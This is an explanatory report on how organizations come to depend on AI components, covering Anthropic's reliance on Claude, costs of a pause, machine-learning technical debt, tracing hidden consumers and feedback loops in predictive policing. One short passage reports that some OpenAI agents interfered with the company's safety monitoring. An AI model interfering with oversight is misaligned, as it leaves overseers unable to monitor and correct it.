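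Before Anthropic released a preview of Claude Code, an agent that writes and edits software, in February 2025, its Claude models wrote a share of the company's merged code in the low single digits. By May 2026 the share was over 80%, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. Going from occasional to routine use therefore took at most fifteen months. Merged code is a better measure than suggested code, much of which engineers ignore, because it has become part of a working system.

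### AI developers as the fastest case

Anthropic made this change while its own staff could see the faults. In late 2025, many of them thought Claude's code was still worse than human code. On the most open-ended tasks, Claude Code completed 76% of sessions without needing correction in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. A Claude model graded the sessions, so these numbers may be off. If they are right, about a quarter of these sessions were still going wrong when Claude was writing most of the company's code.

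Claude has also taken over part of the checking. A Claude reviewer reads every proposed change before it enters the codebase, and in a test on past incidents it would have caught about a third of the bugs that caused them. This improves safety but makes Claude harder to withdraw, because removing it would take away the code's main author and one of its reviewers at once.

The reliance extends beyond programming. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August 2026, AI agents at Anthropic were working six hours for every hour that an employee worked, counting only the agents that employees direct interactively. The following month, the company said that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development (Campbell, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*), though how much this figure means depends on what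 counts as leading.

Other developers publish failures too. OpenAI had disclosed 19 cases of its agents misbehaving by mid-October 2026, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*. Later that month, ABC News reported that some of the company's agents had interfered with its safety monitoring. AI developers therefore have better records of their components' failures than a typical hospital or police force does, but they still rely on those components.

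The most thorough outside evidence on this reliance comes from METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI systems. METR spent 11 weeks at Anthropic studying internal data on models, computing power and staff, and interviewed about 15 employees. It found that Anthropic's models are improving on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributes around 80% of the acceleration to help from AI, according to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026). The estimate of the pace ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier one depending on how METR analyzed the benchmarks, and drops to 1.4 when it includes other companies' models. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives METR's overall range as roughly 1.3 to 3.

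Readers can't check much of the evidence behind METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The report discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. METR also says much of the redacted evidence was open to several interpretations.

Anthropic's own risk reports are weaker evidence of how much it relies on its models. In May, METR (2026) concluded that the February report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research. The report relied partly on a staff survey about model use, which METR considered weak evidence because of its small sample, coarse questions and framing. METR had earlier found that people answer such questions inaccurately. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*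 (2026) agreed with the August report that the catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low, but said those models had plausibly already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Even a company that measures itself this closely may be slow to notice how much it has come to depend on its models.

### What a pause in internal use would cost

Suppose Anthropic stopped using Claude for its own work. The answer to what it would lose depends heavily on which output is counted.

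In the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. If engineers had to fall back to their 2024 pace, they would produce about 12% of the current volume. Anthropic warns that lines of code almost certainly overstate the gain. When it polled 130 research staff in March, the median respondent estimated that they produced about four times as much with the latest model as with none, which would mean they could produce about 25% of their current output without it. The company thinks that estimate is also somewhat high.

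METR's figures imply a smaller loss. Let s be the current pace of improvement divided by the earlier pace, and let a be the share of the acceleration due to AI. If the other causes of the acceleration continued during a pause, the company would lose this share of its current pace:

a × (s − 1) / s

With a = 0.8 and s = 2, the loss is 40%, so a three-month pause would set the company back about five weeks. The loss is 7% if s is 1.1 and 52% if it is 2.9. The formula leaves out any help AI was already giving in the earlier period, so the true loss is probably somewhat higher.

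Code output can rise eightfold while research progress only doubles, because research involves much besides coding. If researchers used to spend half their time on other work, and that work can't go any faster, then even instant code could at most double their progress. Code beyond what that doubling requires may still be useful, but the company would miss it less. Thomas Kwa, a METR researcher who has modeled what the eightfold figure implies for research speed, notes that some of his colleagues disagree with his conclusions.

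The first weeks of a pause would probably be worse than these averages. One employee quoted by Anthropic had not written any code for about five months. Another described days when everything breaks and they realize they no longer know what they have been doing. Engineers would have to relearn old habits on a codebase that Claude mostly wrote. Wilmers and colleagues also found that Anthropic now hires a smaller share of junior technical staff, who might otherwise have done some of the work by hand. However, a pause would free the computing power the agents use, and the company could use it for experiments.

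Milder restrictions can be burdensome too. Wilmers and colleagues estimate that even non-technical employees would need half of their working week to read everything their agents produce. A rule that people must read all agent output before acting on it would therefore use up much of the time the agents save. Sampling the output, or reading only what feeds into important systems, would take much less time but let more errors through.

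A company that paused alone would also fall behind its competitors, which may well worry its managers more than the five weeks. Competitors would gain less if they all paused together. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic called for an industrywide pause in AI development in June, even as the company described its growing reliance on Claude. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic says it would expect its figures on AI-led research, oversight and computing power to shift if developers coordinated on their pace.

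### Pilots that stopped and tools that changed little

Most organizations depend on AI far less than this. The most quoted evidence is a 2025 study from MIT's Project NANDA, which found that about 95% of companies' generative AI pilots had no measurable effect on profit. *The Deployment Wall* (Costa, 2026) reports that the study drew on 150 interviews, about 350 survey responses and 300 deployments. Costa also cites an S&P Global survey of over 1,000 firms, which found that the share abandoning AI projects had risen over the year. RAND's interviews with 65 experts, also cited there, suggested that most AI projects never reach production.

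Costa, who works for the technology services company HCLTech, explains the failures with six stages that a project must pass, from choosing a model to making money from it. If 60% of projects pass each stage, about 5% pass all six. But Costa made up the pass rates for illustration, and different rates would give 5% with four stages or ten. The useful part is the list of obstacles between a trial and real use, such as messy data, access permissions and missing monitoring.

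A pilot can fail to raise profits and still become something people rely on, so the 95% figure is not a rate of abandonment. A sepsis alarm probably has no measurable effect on a hospital's profit either, however much the staff depend on it.

Only 37% of companies told McKinsey that AI had affected their bottom line, according to *The companies getting the most from AI* (Estrada, 2026). That share had not changed in a year, although 80% of the people using AI said it made them more productive, according to *"AI로 일 빨라졌다" 80%…"AI가 이익에 기여" 37%뿐* (ZDNet Korea, 2026). The profit figure also needs careful interpretation, because employees may be using the time saved on things that don't show up in profit, or they may be overestimating how much time they save.

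How widely an organization uses a tool is better evidence of dependence than how much profit the tool brings, because a tool that stays in a small trial rarely replaces the old way of working. Among McKinsey respondents at organizations with revenue above $1 billion, the share who said they were scaling up AI agents rose from 27% to 40% in a year, while the share at smaller organizations stayed at 22%. If respondents mean roughly the same thing by "scaling", the risk of deep dependence on agents is growing mainly in large organizations.

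Employment figures are the most informative about fallbacks. In a survey by Yotzov and colleagues, nine in ten executives reported that AI had not affected employment or productivity at their firms over the past three years. Tabarrok reports that in the Census Bureau's survey from November 2025 to February 2026, 95.7% of answers were that AI had not changed the business's total employment. Most firms therefore still employ about as many people as before, and many of those people could presumably return to the old procedure. But a steady headcount doesn't guarantee that they could handle all the work. In the earlier example, all ten case workers kept their jobs but could cover only 53% of the load.

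### Which components embed quickly

Components seem to become part of critical work fastest when they are easy to add, when other people or systems can use their output directly, and when their errors appear late or affect somebody else.

The best-supported explanation for fast adoption is that the component takes little work to install. Epic's sepsis model came with record systems that hospitals already had, whereas many of the projects Costa describes stalled on connecting a model to company data. Small businesses show a similar pattern. *How small businesses are really using AI around the country* (Scribner, 2026) reports a survey of 2,474 graduates of a Goldman Sachs training program, in which 64% used AI for written marketing content and 15% for writing or fixing software. A chatbot can draft an advertisement without being connected to other systems. But some of the gap must exist because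 most small businesses need advertisements and few write software.

Using the output directly probably matters because it removes a chance to reject it. A doctor can ignore a sepsis score on a screen, but merged code runs until someone changes it, and programmers soon write more code that relies on it.

The evidence is mixed on whether errors that people notice quickly slow adoption. The sepsis model's false alarms were obvious at once, and it lost users because of them, while Whisper kept spreading despite inventing sentences that may harm a patient only months later. But Anthropic's engineers have to deal with many of Claude's mistakes themselves, often within minutes, and Claude spread there faster than either medical tool did in hospitals. A large enough benefit can apparently make people tolerate errors they see every day.

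This pattern only suggests where to look first. It rests on a handful of cases, most of them known because the component spread, and nobody has counted the convenient, easy to connect tools that people tried for a week and forgot. An organization can get better evidence by listing every AI tool it has tried, including the ones it dropped, and noting how much work each took to connect, what used its output and who ran into its errors. With twenty or thirty entries, it could see whether the tools that became routine within a year differ from the rest.

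## Finding every system that uses the component's output

A component's output is often used in more places than its owners know. A delivery company's forecasts, for example, may feed the customer app, the couriers' schedule and a spreadsheet that someone in finance updates every Friday. If assessors overlook the spreadsheet, they will underestimate the cost of withdrawing the forecasts.

*Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (Sculley, Holt and colleagues, 2015), written by ten engineers at Google, is the founding account of how such connections build up. It argues that machine learning systems are fairly quick and cheap to build but expensive to maintain. Much of the expense comes from data, which can tie systems together without leaving any sign in their code. The engineers reported their experience and did not measure a sample of systems, so the paper is a good guide to what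 can go wrong but does not show how often it does. *On AI Safety and Security Technical Debt in Engineering AI-Enabled Systems* (Tukur, Adeyemo and colleagues, 2026), a review of 60 studies, classes it as a conceptual essay.

### How systems become tied to a model

The weight a model learns for each input depends on all the others. Suppose a delivery forecast uses distance, rain and time of day, and the company switches to a weather service that reports rain more often. When the team next trains the model, the weight on rain will probably fall, and the weights on distance and time of day will shift to compensate. Sculley and colleagues call this entanglement, and sum it up as "Changing Anything Changes Everything." It means that a team that restricts one input has to retest the whole model.

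An undeclared consumer is a system or team that uses a model's output without the model's owners knowing. Suppose the forecasting team writes its forecasts to a shared log to help with debugging, and an analyst in finance starts using the log to predict overtime. Months later the forecasting team switches its forecasts from minutes to seconds, and the overtime forecast rises sixtyfold. No rule prohibited the analyst from using the log. The Google engineers observed that engineers working to a deadline will use the most convenient data they can find unless something stops them. Developers who trained other models on Whisper's transcripts are undeclared consumers too, and OpenAI cannot list them all because anyone can download Whisper.

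Even a declared consumer has a problem if its input keeps changing, which Sculley and colleagues call an unstable data dependency. In *Production Machine Learning Pipelines*, Xin, Miao and colleagues (2021) studied 3,000 of Google's pipelines, the chains of programs that prepare data, train models and put them into use. The average pipeline updated its models seven times a day, although only one retraining in four produced a model that went into use. An input can also disappear. In an example from the Google engineers, a company switches to new product numbers but keeps the old ones as an extra input to its model. A year later someone deletes the code that fills in the old numbers, and the model fails on every product for which it still relied on them.

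Glue code moves data into and out of a general-purpose package. At the delivery company, it might convert street addresses into the format a forecasting package expects, then convert the package's output into minutes. Because glue code is written around the quirks of one package, trying another takes a lot of work. Sculley and colleagues estimated that a mature system might be at most 5% machine learning code and at least 95% glue code.

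Configuration debt builds up in the settings around a model. A settings file might make the forecasting system ignore four days in September when a sensor was faulty, and label any delivery over 45 minutes as late. In a mature system, these settings can take up far more lines than the ordinary code, and teams often don't test them. Settings chosen by hand for one version of a model may be wrong for the next. The British police will have this problem when they replace their face-matching algorithm, because a match threshold chosen for the old algorithm's scores may let through too many or too few faces with the new one.

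### A correction cascade, step by step

Suppose a model overestimates every delivery time by 10 minutes. The app team notices this and subtracts 10 minutes before showing arrival times to customers. That takes an afternoon, whereas getting the model fixed would have meant waiting for the forecasting team. Some months later, the forecasting team corrects the error. The app still subtracts 10 minutes, so the arrival times it shows are now 10 minutes too early.

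Sculley and colleagues call a chain of such fixes a correction cascade. Longer chains cause more trouble. Suppose the app team had subtracted 12 minutes instead of 10, leaving the app's times 2 minutes too low. Suppose also that the courier team, which schedules drivers from those times, had added 2 minutes to compensate. The table shows how many minutes too high or too low each forecast would be after different repairs.

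| Repair | Model | Customer app | Courier schedule |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | +10 | −2 | 0 |
| Fix the model only | 0 | −12 | −10 |
| Subtract 10 in the app instead of 12 | +10 | 0 | +2 |
| Fix the model and remove both corrections | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Fixing the model alone makes the schedule wrong by 10 minutes, and fixing the app alone makes it wrong by 2. If the company judges changes by whether couriers run on time, it will reject both repairs, even though each removes an error. The Google engineers call this an improvement deadlock. The company can escape it by changing all three systems on the same day, but only if the forecasting team knows the other two exist.

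Withdrawing the model would cause the same problem as fixing it. If dispatchers estimated every delivery time perfectly instead, the app would still subtract 12 minutes from their estimates. Workarounds added for safety can fail this way too. Suppose a clinic handled Whisper's invented sentences by deleting whatever followed a long pause. Once a better version stopped inventing text, the rule would delete only what people had really said.

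If the app team used a trained model instead of a fixed subtraction, retraining it would remove the 10-minute error, because the model would learn to make no correction. But retraining doesn't always help. *Fixes That Fail* (Wu, Guo and colleagues, 2021) describes an experiment in which one model judged distances from pairs of camera images and another used its output to find cars. The researchers replaced the distance model with one that had a lower error on its own test (1.21 instead of 1.28) and retrained the car detector. The detector's average precision, a score that rewards finding more cars with fewer false detections, fell from 39.91 to 38.75.

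The new distance model was more accurate within 20 meters and less accurate beyond that, and most of the cars were far away. One of two pedestrian detectors declined more, from 34.42 to 27.64. When the researchers trained that detector only on people within 20 meters, the new distance model improved its results from 30.53 to 34.20. The fix was to change the detector's training data, which in a company only the detector's owners could do.

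Wu and colleagues built the two distance models to make different kinds of error and tested them on a standard set of driving images, so their experiment shows only that such a failure can happen. They note that improving one model often improves the models that depend on it. Still, a team that fixes a fault cannot assume everyone downstream will benefit.

### What later studies found

*A Large-Scale Study of Model Integration in ML-Enabled Software Systems* (Sens, Knopp and colleagues, 2024) is the best check on the 5% estimate. It covers 2,928 open-source Python projects and counts a function as machine learning code if it belonged to a model, created one or called a machine learning library. On average, 34% of functions met this test, and 42% of files were related to machine learning. In the projects that applied machine learning to a practical problem for users, the shares were 24% of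 functions and 31% of files.

These shares are far above 5%, but the two estimates don't measure quite the same thing. Many of the open-source projects were libraries or demonstrations, which have less need than commercial products for features such as billing and user accounts. Sens and colleagues also counted any function that calls a machine learning library, and the Google engineers would have called some of those functions glue. Most of the code is outside the model by either estimate. The exact share matters less to an assessor than whether the model's code is separate from the rest. *The Product Beyond the Model* (2023), which covers 30 open-source products in detail, reports unusually low modularity between model code and other code. Someone looking for every use of a model in such a product would have to read most of the product's code.

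A correction cascade requires one model to use another's output. Sens and colleagues examined 26 applications closely and found that 23 had more than one model, but only 7 passed one model's output to another. The most common arrangement was a choice between models for the same task, which carries less risk of a cascade. They cite an earlier study by Nahar and colleagues in which 60% of systems had several models and 23% had models that interacted. In both studies, about a quarter of the systems had the kind of connection that worried the Google engineers. The share could be higher inside large companies, since Xin and colleagues described model chaining at Google in 2021 as increasingly common.

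Undeclared consumers are harder to count because the people best placed to report them don't know about them. Recupito, Pecorelli and colleagues (2024), in *Technical debt in AI-enabled systems*, surveyed 53 practitioners in August 2022 and asked 37 of them about this problem. Thirty called it highly severe, mainly because open access to a model is a security risk. Yet 14 said they had never encountered it, 15 said they rarely had, and only 8 had encountered it at least sometimes.

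Recupito and colleagues suspect that practitioners are missing many undeclared consumers, which is plausible because people discover them only when something breaks. But 24 of the 53 respondents worked at companies with fewer than ten employees, where few other teams could use a model's output unnoticed. The survey therefore can't show whether undeclared consumers are rare or just hard to see in large organizations.

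Tukur and colleagues found glue code mentioned in 30% of the studies they reviewed, second only to data quality problems at 45%. These figures measure how often researchers write about a problem, not how common it is in practice, and many of those researchers took their list of problems from the Google paper.

### Language models and agents

Teams that build on language models write corrections in plain English. *Governing Technical Debt in Agentic AI Systems* (Hydari, Iqbal and Ramasubbu, 2026) describes prompt cascades, in which a team adds "be polite" to the model's standing instructions after one complaint and "do not promise refunds" after another, until nobody can safely edit the list. Like the app team's subtraction, these instructions can cause errors when the model improves. For example, if a team told a curt model to apologize in every reply, a more courteous replacement might apologize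 twice.

Many organizations rent their language model, so the supplier can replace it without any change to the application. The accumulated instructions then apply to a model they weren't written for.

Some evidence suggests that prompts are a common source of problems. *PromptDebt* (2025) searched 93,142 Python files for comments in which programmers admitted to a shortcut involving a language model. Prompts were the main source, and plain instructions accounted for a larger share of the problems than any other kind of prompt (37.7%). More than half of the admitted shortcuts involved OpenAI's services, but this may only reflect how many programmers used them.

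*Self-Admitted Technical Debt in LLM Software* (Selvanayagam, Ghaleb and Abdellatif, 2026) compared 159 language model projects with the same number of older machine learning projects. Programmers admitted to shortcuts about as often in both, in 3.95% of comments in the language model projects and 4.10% in the others. They eventually removed about half of all the shortcuts they admitted to, but only 4.2% of those that were the first in their file. If this also holds in companies, a correction added early will probably still be there when the organization tries to withdraw the model.

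These rates are rough, because the software that picked out the comments was wrong in 166 of the 377 cases that Selvanayagam and colleagues checked by hand. Programmers also can only admit to shortcuts they know about, so the comments won't reveal a team that doesn't know which systems use its component's output.

Agents add another kind of connection, because each may act on the previous one's output. Hydari and colleagues describe an insurance workflow that one of them observed, in which separate agents for car, home and life policies ran one after another. The design worked, but each agent added a delay and another point of failure, and changing one could mean retesting the whole chain.

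Whether agents run in sequence or side by side affects how long they take and whether one agent's mistake affects another's answer. If each agent takes 20 seconds and completes its step correctly 95% of the time, three in a row take 60 seconds and all succeed 86% of the time. Ten in a row all succeed only 60% of the time. Running the three insurance agents side by side, as Hydari and colleagues recommend for such cases, would cut the wait to 20 seconds. The chance that all three succeed would still be 86%, but a mistake about the car policy could no longer affect the answer about the home. Agents that need each other's results can't run this way.

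The insurance workflow is the only case the paper reports from observation. The rest consists of concepts and proposals, including a central gateway for models and a register of every agent, prompt and tool. The model of debt growth that Hydari and colleagues tried out in a simulation also combines the scores for six kinds of debt into a weighted total, with an extra term for each pair of problems that make each other worse. With only two kinds of debt, the total would be

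total = w₁ × prompts + w₂ × tools + w₁₂ × prompts × tools

Suppose prompts score 0.6 and tools score 0.5. With both main weights at 0.5 and the pair weight at 0.2, the total is 0.30 + 0.25 + 0.06 = 0.61. The pair term accounts for entanglement, because fixing the prompts also makes the weak tools less harmful. Since the weights are guesses, the total is mainly useful for tracking whether one workflow gets better or worse over time.

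### Tracing the consumers

No single method finds every consumer, so an assessor should use several, starting with the cheapest.

Access logs list the accounts that have called the component. The log has to cover the organization's longest working cycle, because 30 days of records can miss a program that runs once a quarter. Logs also miss anyone who reads a stored copy of the output. Suppose the delivery company's log shows five accounts, one of which exports the forecasts every night to a shared database that supplies twelve reports. The log would count those twelve reports as one consumer. Teams that share a password or access key will also look like one consumer.

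Next, the assessor finds a named owner for each account and asks what they use the output for, how they correct it, and what would stop without it. Owners are the best source on corrections, which don't appear in logs. But some will have changed jobs, and others may exaggerate their needs for fear of losing access, so searching the code and settings files also helps. Programmers often label their workarounds, as in this comment quoted by Selvanayagam and colleagues: "HACK: No official tokenizer available for Claude 3." A search for the component's name near words like "hack" or "temporary" might have turned up the app team's subtraction.

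A dependency map shows which systems feed which, so an assessor can follow the output through the shared database to the twelve reports and whatever uses them. Software can draw part of the map. Google's pipelines automatically recorded every dataset, program run and model, and Xin and colleagues found up to 6,900 entries for a single pipeline. But those records stop when a model goes into service, so they don't show who reads its predictions. The Google engineers also describe a tool that checks whether every data source is labeled, which lets a team trace all of its dependencies. Neither method records a manager pasting an AI summary into an email. This gap is probably larger for language models than for older models, because people can use their output directly.

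Logs and maps show that a system reads the output, but not how much the system depends on it. If the system is a trained model, its owners can retrain it without the component's output and measure how much worse it performs. Sculley and colleagues recommend doing this regularly for every input to find the ones that add little, which takes 50 rounds of training for a model with 50 inputs.

Removing inputs one at a time can hide how much a model depends on the component being withdrawn. Suppose the courier team's model uses both the delivery forecast and the arrival time shown in the app, which comes from the same forecast. If the team removes either one, the model's output barely changes, because the other carries the same information. Both inputs look dispensable, but withdrawing the component would remove them together. To see the effect of a withdrawal, the team has to remove every input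 derived from the component in a single test.

The most direct method is to switch the component off briefly, after telling everyone when and why. The announcement may prompt people to report uses that nobody had recorded. It also gives them time to prepare, so the test will cause less disruption than a real emergency. A short test will miss most occasional users. A program that reads the output once a day, at no fixed time, has about a 4% chance of reading it during a one-hour outage. The test may also miss systems that keep a recent copy of the output, because they can keep working normally for hours.

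Some systems fail without reporting an error. If the forecast is missing, the app might treat the delivery time as zero and tell customers that their parcel has arrived. The testers should check what each system produces during the outage, as well as its error messages. They can't count on automatic tests for this. Only a third of the projects Sens and colleagues studied had any unit tests, which are small automatic checks on individual functions, and in a typical project that had them, the tests directly covered 6% of the functions. If an outage could hurt someone, as with a sepsis alarm, the organization should run the test on a copy of the system.

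Comparing two methods gives a rough idea of how many consumers are still missing. Suppose the logs show 20 consumers and a switch-off shows 15, with 12 appearing in both, for 23 in all. The logs include 12 of the 15 found by the switch-off, or 80%. If they include the same share of all consumers, the total is 20 ÷ 0.8 = 25, and two remain to be found. This estimate assumes that a consumer missed by one method is no more likely to be missed by the other. Both methods would probably miss a spreadsheet that someone fills in by hand each quarter, so the true number is likely to be higher.

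### Preventing hidden consumers, and what it costs

An organization can avoid most of this searching by giving each system that uses the output its own access key from the start, with a named owner and a stated purpose. But if approval takes two weeks, an engineer with a deadline will get the data from a colleague who already has a key, and the new system will be harder to find than if there had been no rule. A short form with immediate approval gives the component's owners nearly all the information they need.

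The Google engineers also suggest service-level agreements, in which the owners of a model promise its consumers a certain standard of service. Such a promise can delay a safety fix. If the forecasting team has agreed to give 90 days' notice of any change, it must leave a dangerous fault in place for that long unless the agreement exempts urgent repairs.

A common interface is a layer of software between the model and everything that uses it. It reduces glue code, because a team that changes the model has to adapt only the interface. Hydari and colleagues propose a gateway that does this for language models and can send requests to different models without changes to the applications. It also gives the organization one complete log and one place to apply a restriction. But a fault in the gateway can stop every consumer at once, and the gateway will probably attract more consumers because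 it makes the model easier to use.

Although an interface can guarantee that a forecast arrives in minutes and in the right format, a new model may still make different mistakes from the old one. The app team's subtraction would therefore cause just as much trouble with an interface as without one. Hydari and colleagues accept that teams would still have to retest their applications after a change of model.

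Versioned copies deal with that problem more directly. The forecasting team publishes the corrected forecast next to the old one, and each consumer switches to it after removing its own correction. This avoids the deadlock, but the team has to maintain two versions, and the faulty one stays in use until the last consumer switches. If the fault is a safety problem, the team should set a date for switching off the old version when it releases the new one.

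## Testing whether the component has changed its own evidence

A component's output can also affect the data that people later use to retrain or evaluate it. Suppose the delivery company's model predicts long waits in one suburb. The app shows those waits, and customers there stop ordering. The company then collects no new delivery times from the suburb, so it has no way to notice if the forecast is badly wrong.

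In a feedback loop, a model's output changes the data later used to train or judge it. "Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems", a paper from Google, distinguishes direct loops from hidden ones. In a direct loop, a model influences which data it will learn from, as the delivery forecast does. In a hidden loop, two systems affect each other through the world without any connection in software, so a dependency map would show no link between them. For example, a hospital might use one model to warn of kidney injury and another to predict deaths. Doctors treat the patients the kidney model flags, some who would have died survive, and the death model then learns from outcomes that the kidney model helped change.

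An assessor looking for a feedback loop can start by asking whether anyone acts on the component's output, and whether that action changes the outcome or the chance that someone records it. If it does, and the records are later used for training or to calculate performance figures, those figures may be misleading.

### An urn model of predictive policing

Predictive policing software forecasts where crime will happen so that police can patrol there. Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, represent it as an urn of colored balls. One officer covers two neighborhoods, A and B. Red balls stand for recorded incidents in A, and black balls for recorded incidents in B. Each day in the model has two steps:

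1. Someone draws a ball at random and puts it back. Its color decides where the officer goes, so if 60% of the balls are red, the officer has a 60% chance of going to A.
2. If the officer discovers a crime, someone adds a ball of the same color. Otherwise the urn stays as it was. Crimes in the other neighborhood add nothing, because nobody was there to see them.

The aim is for each neighborhood's share of patrols to match its share of crime. If both have the same crime rate, the urn usually misses this target. The share of red balls settles at a random value, and the starting balls determine which values are likely. With one ball of each color at the start, every final share is equally likely. If the urn starts with 60 red and 40 black balls because police used to patrol A more, the red share will probably settle between 50% and 70%. An officer who chose where to patrol by tossing a fair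 coin would eventually learn that the two rates were equal.

When the two neighborhoods have different crime rates, the officer eventually goes to only one of them. Suppose a visit to A has a 10% chance of finding a crime and a visit to B has an 11% chance. When the urn is evenly split, B gains an average of 11 balls for every 10 that A gains. B's share of the urn rises, so the officer visits B more often, and those visits add more balls for B. Eventually B gets all the patrols, although it has only 52% of the crime.

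The drift can be very slow, however. If the urn starts with ten balls of each color and the officer makes one visit a day, B's share would take about 37 years to reach 60%, ignoring chance. The drift is faster when crime rates differ more, or when the software discards old data so that each new incident counts for more. The 10% and 11% example is therefore a better guide to the direction of the drift than to its speed.

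### Residents' reports and the correction

Residents report crimes wherever the officer happens to be. These reports add balls of both colors every day, so neither neighborhood can vanish from the urn. But the officer's own discoveries still add extra balls for the neighborhood visited, so some of the bias remains. Ensign and colleagues derive the share of patrols that the quieter neighborhood ends up with:

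x = (1 + κ)/2 − √[((1 + κ)/2)² − λκ]

Here λ is the quieter neighborhood's true share of crime. If reports and discoveries carry equal weight, κ is the sum of the two neighborhoods' reporting rates divided by the difference between their discovery rates. In the example, λ is 10/21 and κ is 0.21 ÷ 0.01 = 21, so A gets 46.4% of patrols and B gets 53.6%.

The table shows the formula's results for this example and for two pairs of areas in Oakland, California, that Ensign and colleagues used in their experiment.

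| Pair of areas | Busier area's share of crime | Its patrols, discoveries only | Its patrols, with residents' reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crime rates of 10% and 11% | 52.4% | 100% | 53.6% |
| Oakland, two areas with most recorded incidents | 56.7% | 100% | 59.9% |
| Oakland, top area and a random one | 61.0% | 100% | 65.9% |

Residents' reports remove most of the problem in all three cases. The remaining error is larger where crime rates differ more, which is also where a forecast would be most useful. The formula also assumes that residents report crime at its true rate everywhere. If people in one neighborhood distrust the police and rarely call them, their reports will introduce another bias.

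The proposed correction draws a second ball whenever the officer discovers a crime, and adds the incident to the urn only if the two balls differ in color. Suppose 90% of the balls are red, the color for A, and crime rates are equal. The officer goes to A nine times as often as to B and finds nine times as many crimes there. The second draw discards 90% of the discoveries in A and 10% of those in B, so the urn gains the same number of each color. Residents' reports are added without a second draw, since they don't depend on where the officer went.

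A police force could filter its data this way without seeing the vendor's code. But it would need to know how likely each area was to get a patrol, and would have to discard most of what officers find in the places they visit most often.

### What the Oakland experiment can show

For their experiment, Ensign and colleagues used data that Kristian Lum and William Isaac had assembled for an earlier simulation. They used past police records to set the starting balls and estimates of drug use, based on public health data, to set the true crime rates. Police had recorded 609 incidents in the area with the most and 7 in the randomly chosen area, which is 87 times as many. Estimated drug use was only 56% higher in the first area, at 3.69 incidents a day compared with 2.36.

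They ran the urn 1,000 times for 1,000 simulated days, removing each ball with a 1% chance per day to imitate software that discards old data. When they used only discoveries, patrols converged on the busiest area. They then ran the algorithm behind PredPol, a widely used commercial product, 300 times for a simulated year. Its patrol shares varied widely from run to run and did not settle at the right values. With the correction, the shares stayed around the right values but were very noisy.

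The experiment used simulated officers, who always go where the software sends them and discover crime at exactly its true rate. Drug use is also an unfavorable case for the software, because drug offenses seldom have a victim who calls the police. The experiment is good evidence that such an algorithm can create a loop when police feed it their own discoveries, but it can't show that any police force had such a loop.

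### The reply from field trials

PredPol's developers answered that real systems mostly learn from crimes that victims report. *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?* (Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler, 2018) examined arrests from a trial in three divisions of the Los Angeles Police Department between 2011 and 2013. Every day, officers received a map with 20 small boxes to patrol, drawn by either an algorithm or a human analyst. The choice between them was random each day, and the officers did not know which had drawn the boxes. The algorithm used reports of burglary, car theft and theft from vehicles.

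The proportions of arrested people who were Black, Latino or white did not differ significantly between the algorithm's days and the other days. Total arrests in each division were about the same or slightly lower on the algorithm's days. Arrests inside the boxes roughly doubled, for example from 102 to 208 in the Southwest division. But the algorithm's boxes also contained more reported crime, and arrests per crime there were almost unchanged (10.3% and 10.7%).

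This is decent evidence against the worst fears about that system. It doesn't rule out the loop in the urn model, because the algorithm did not learn from arrests. If a department trained its software on arrests, the extra arrests inside the boxes would be the kind of data that starts a loop. The trial also compared an algorithm with an analyst, so it can't detect a bias that both share. Brantingham and colleagues acknowledge this last limit, and say pessimism may be warranted if police give such software data on arrests or discretionary crimes.

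Brantingham and Mohler both worked on the original study, *Randomized controlled field trials of predictive policing* (Mohler, Short and colleagues, 2015). Several of the researchers had a financial stake in PredPol, according to *What Works in American Policing Part 6*, an overview from the R Street Institute, a US think tank. The study found a 7.4% drop in crime with the algorithm's maps at average patrol time, and 3.5% with the analysts' maps. CrimeSolutions, a US Justice Department site, presents the 7.4% as a reduction compared with the analysts' patrols. Brantingham and colleagues say the estimates are too imprecise to establish that the algorithm did better.

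A trial in Pittsburgh used a comparison closer to what an assessor needs. Fitzpatrick, Gorr and Neill (2020), in *Policing Chronic and Temporary Hot Spots of Violent Crime*, split each of the city's six police zones in half. For a year, the police received predictions for one half of each zone, alternating halves every week. The researchers also calculated predictions for the other half but withheld them from the police. The hot spots that police knew about had 24 fewer serious violent crimes, a reduction of 25.3%, and the researchers found no evidence of excessive arrests. They stress that this depended on officers engaging with residents rather than making aggressive stops.

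### Performative prediction

Policing is one case of a wider problem. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, offer a general theory of models that change what they predict. Their main example is a bank that charges risky borrowers more interest, which makes those borrowers more likely to default. The bank retrains its model by this rule:

θₜ₊₁ = the θ that minimizes the average loss ℓ(Z; θ), over cases Z drawn from D(θₜ)

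θ stands for the model's settings, ℓ for its error on a case, and D(θₜ) for the data the world produces while the current model is in use. In words, the bank uses the model, collects the cases that occur under it, fits the best model to those cases, and starts again.

Suppose the default rate is 10% plus half the rate the bank predicts. The bank first predicts 10% and observes 15%. It retrains, predicts 15% and observes 17.5%, then predicts 17.5% and observes 18.75%. Each round halves the gap between the predicted and observed rates, and both approach 20%. At 20% the two rates match, so retraining would no longer change the model. Perdomo and colleagues call such a model performatively stable.

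They prove that retraining settles on a single stable model if

ε < γ/β

where ε measures how far the data move when the model changes, γ how sharply the error grows as the model moves away from the best fit, and β how strongly the slope of the error responds to changes in the data or the model. Roughly, the world must react weakly to the model compared with how firmly the data pin down the best fit. In the bank example with squared error, γ/β is 1 and ε is 0.5, so the condition holds. If each extra point of predicted risk added more than one point to actual defaults, the prediction would climb with every retraining until it hit 100%.

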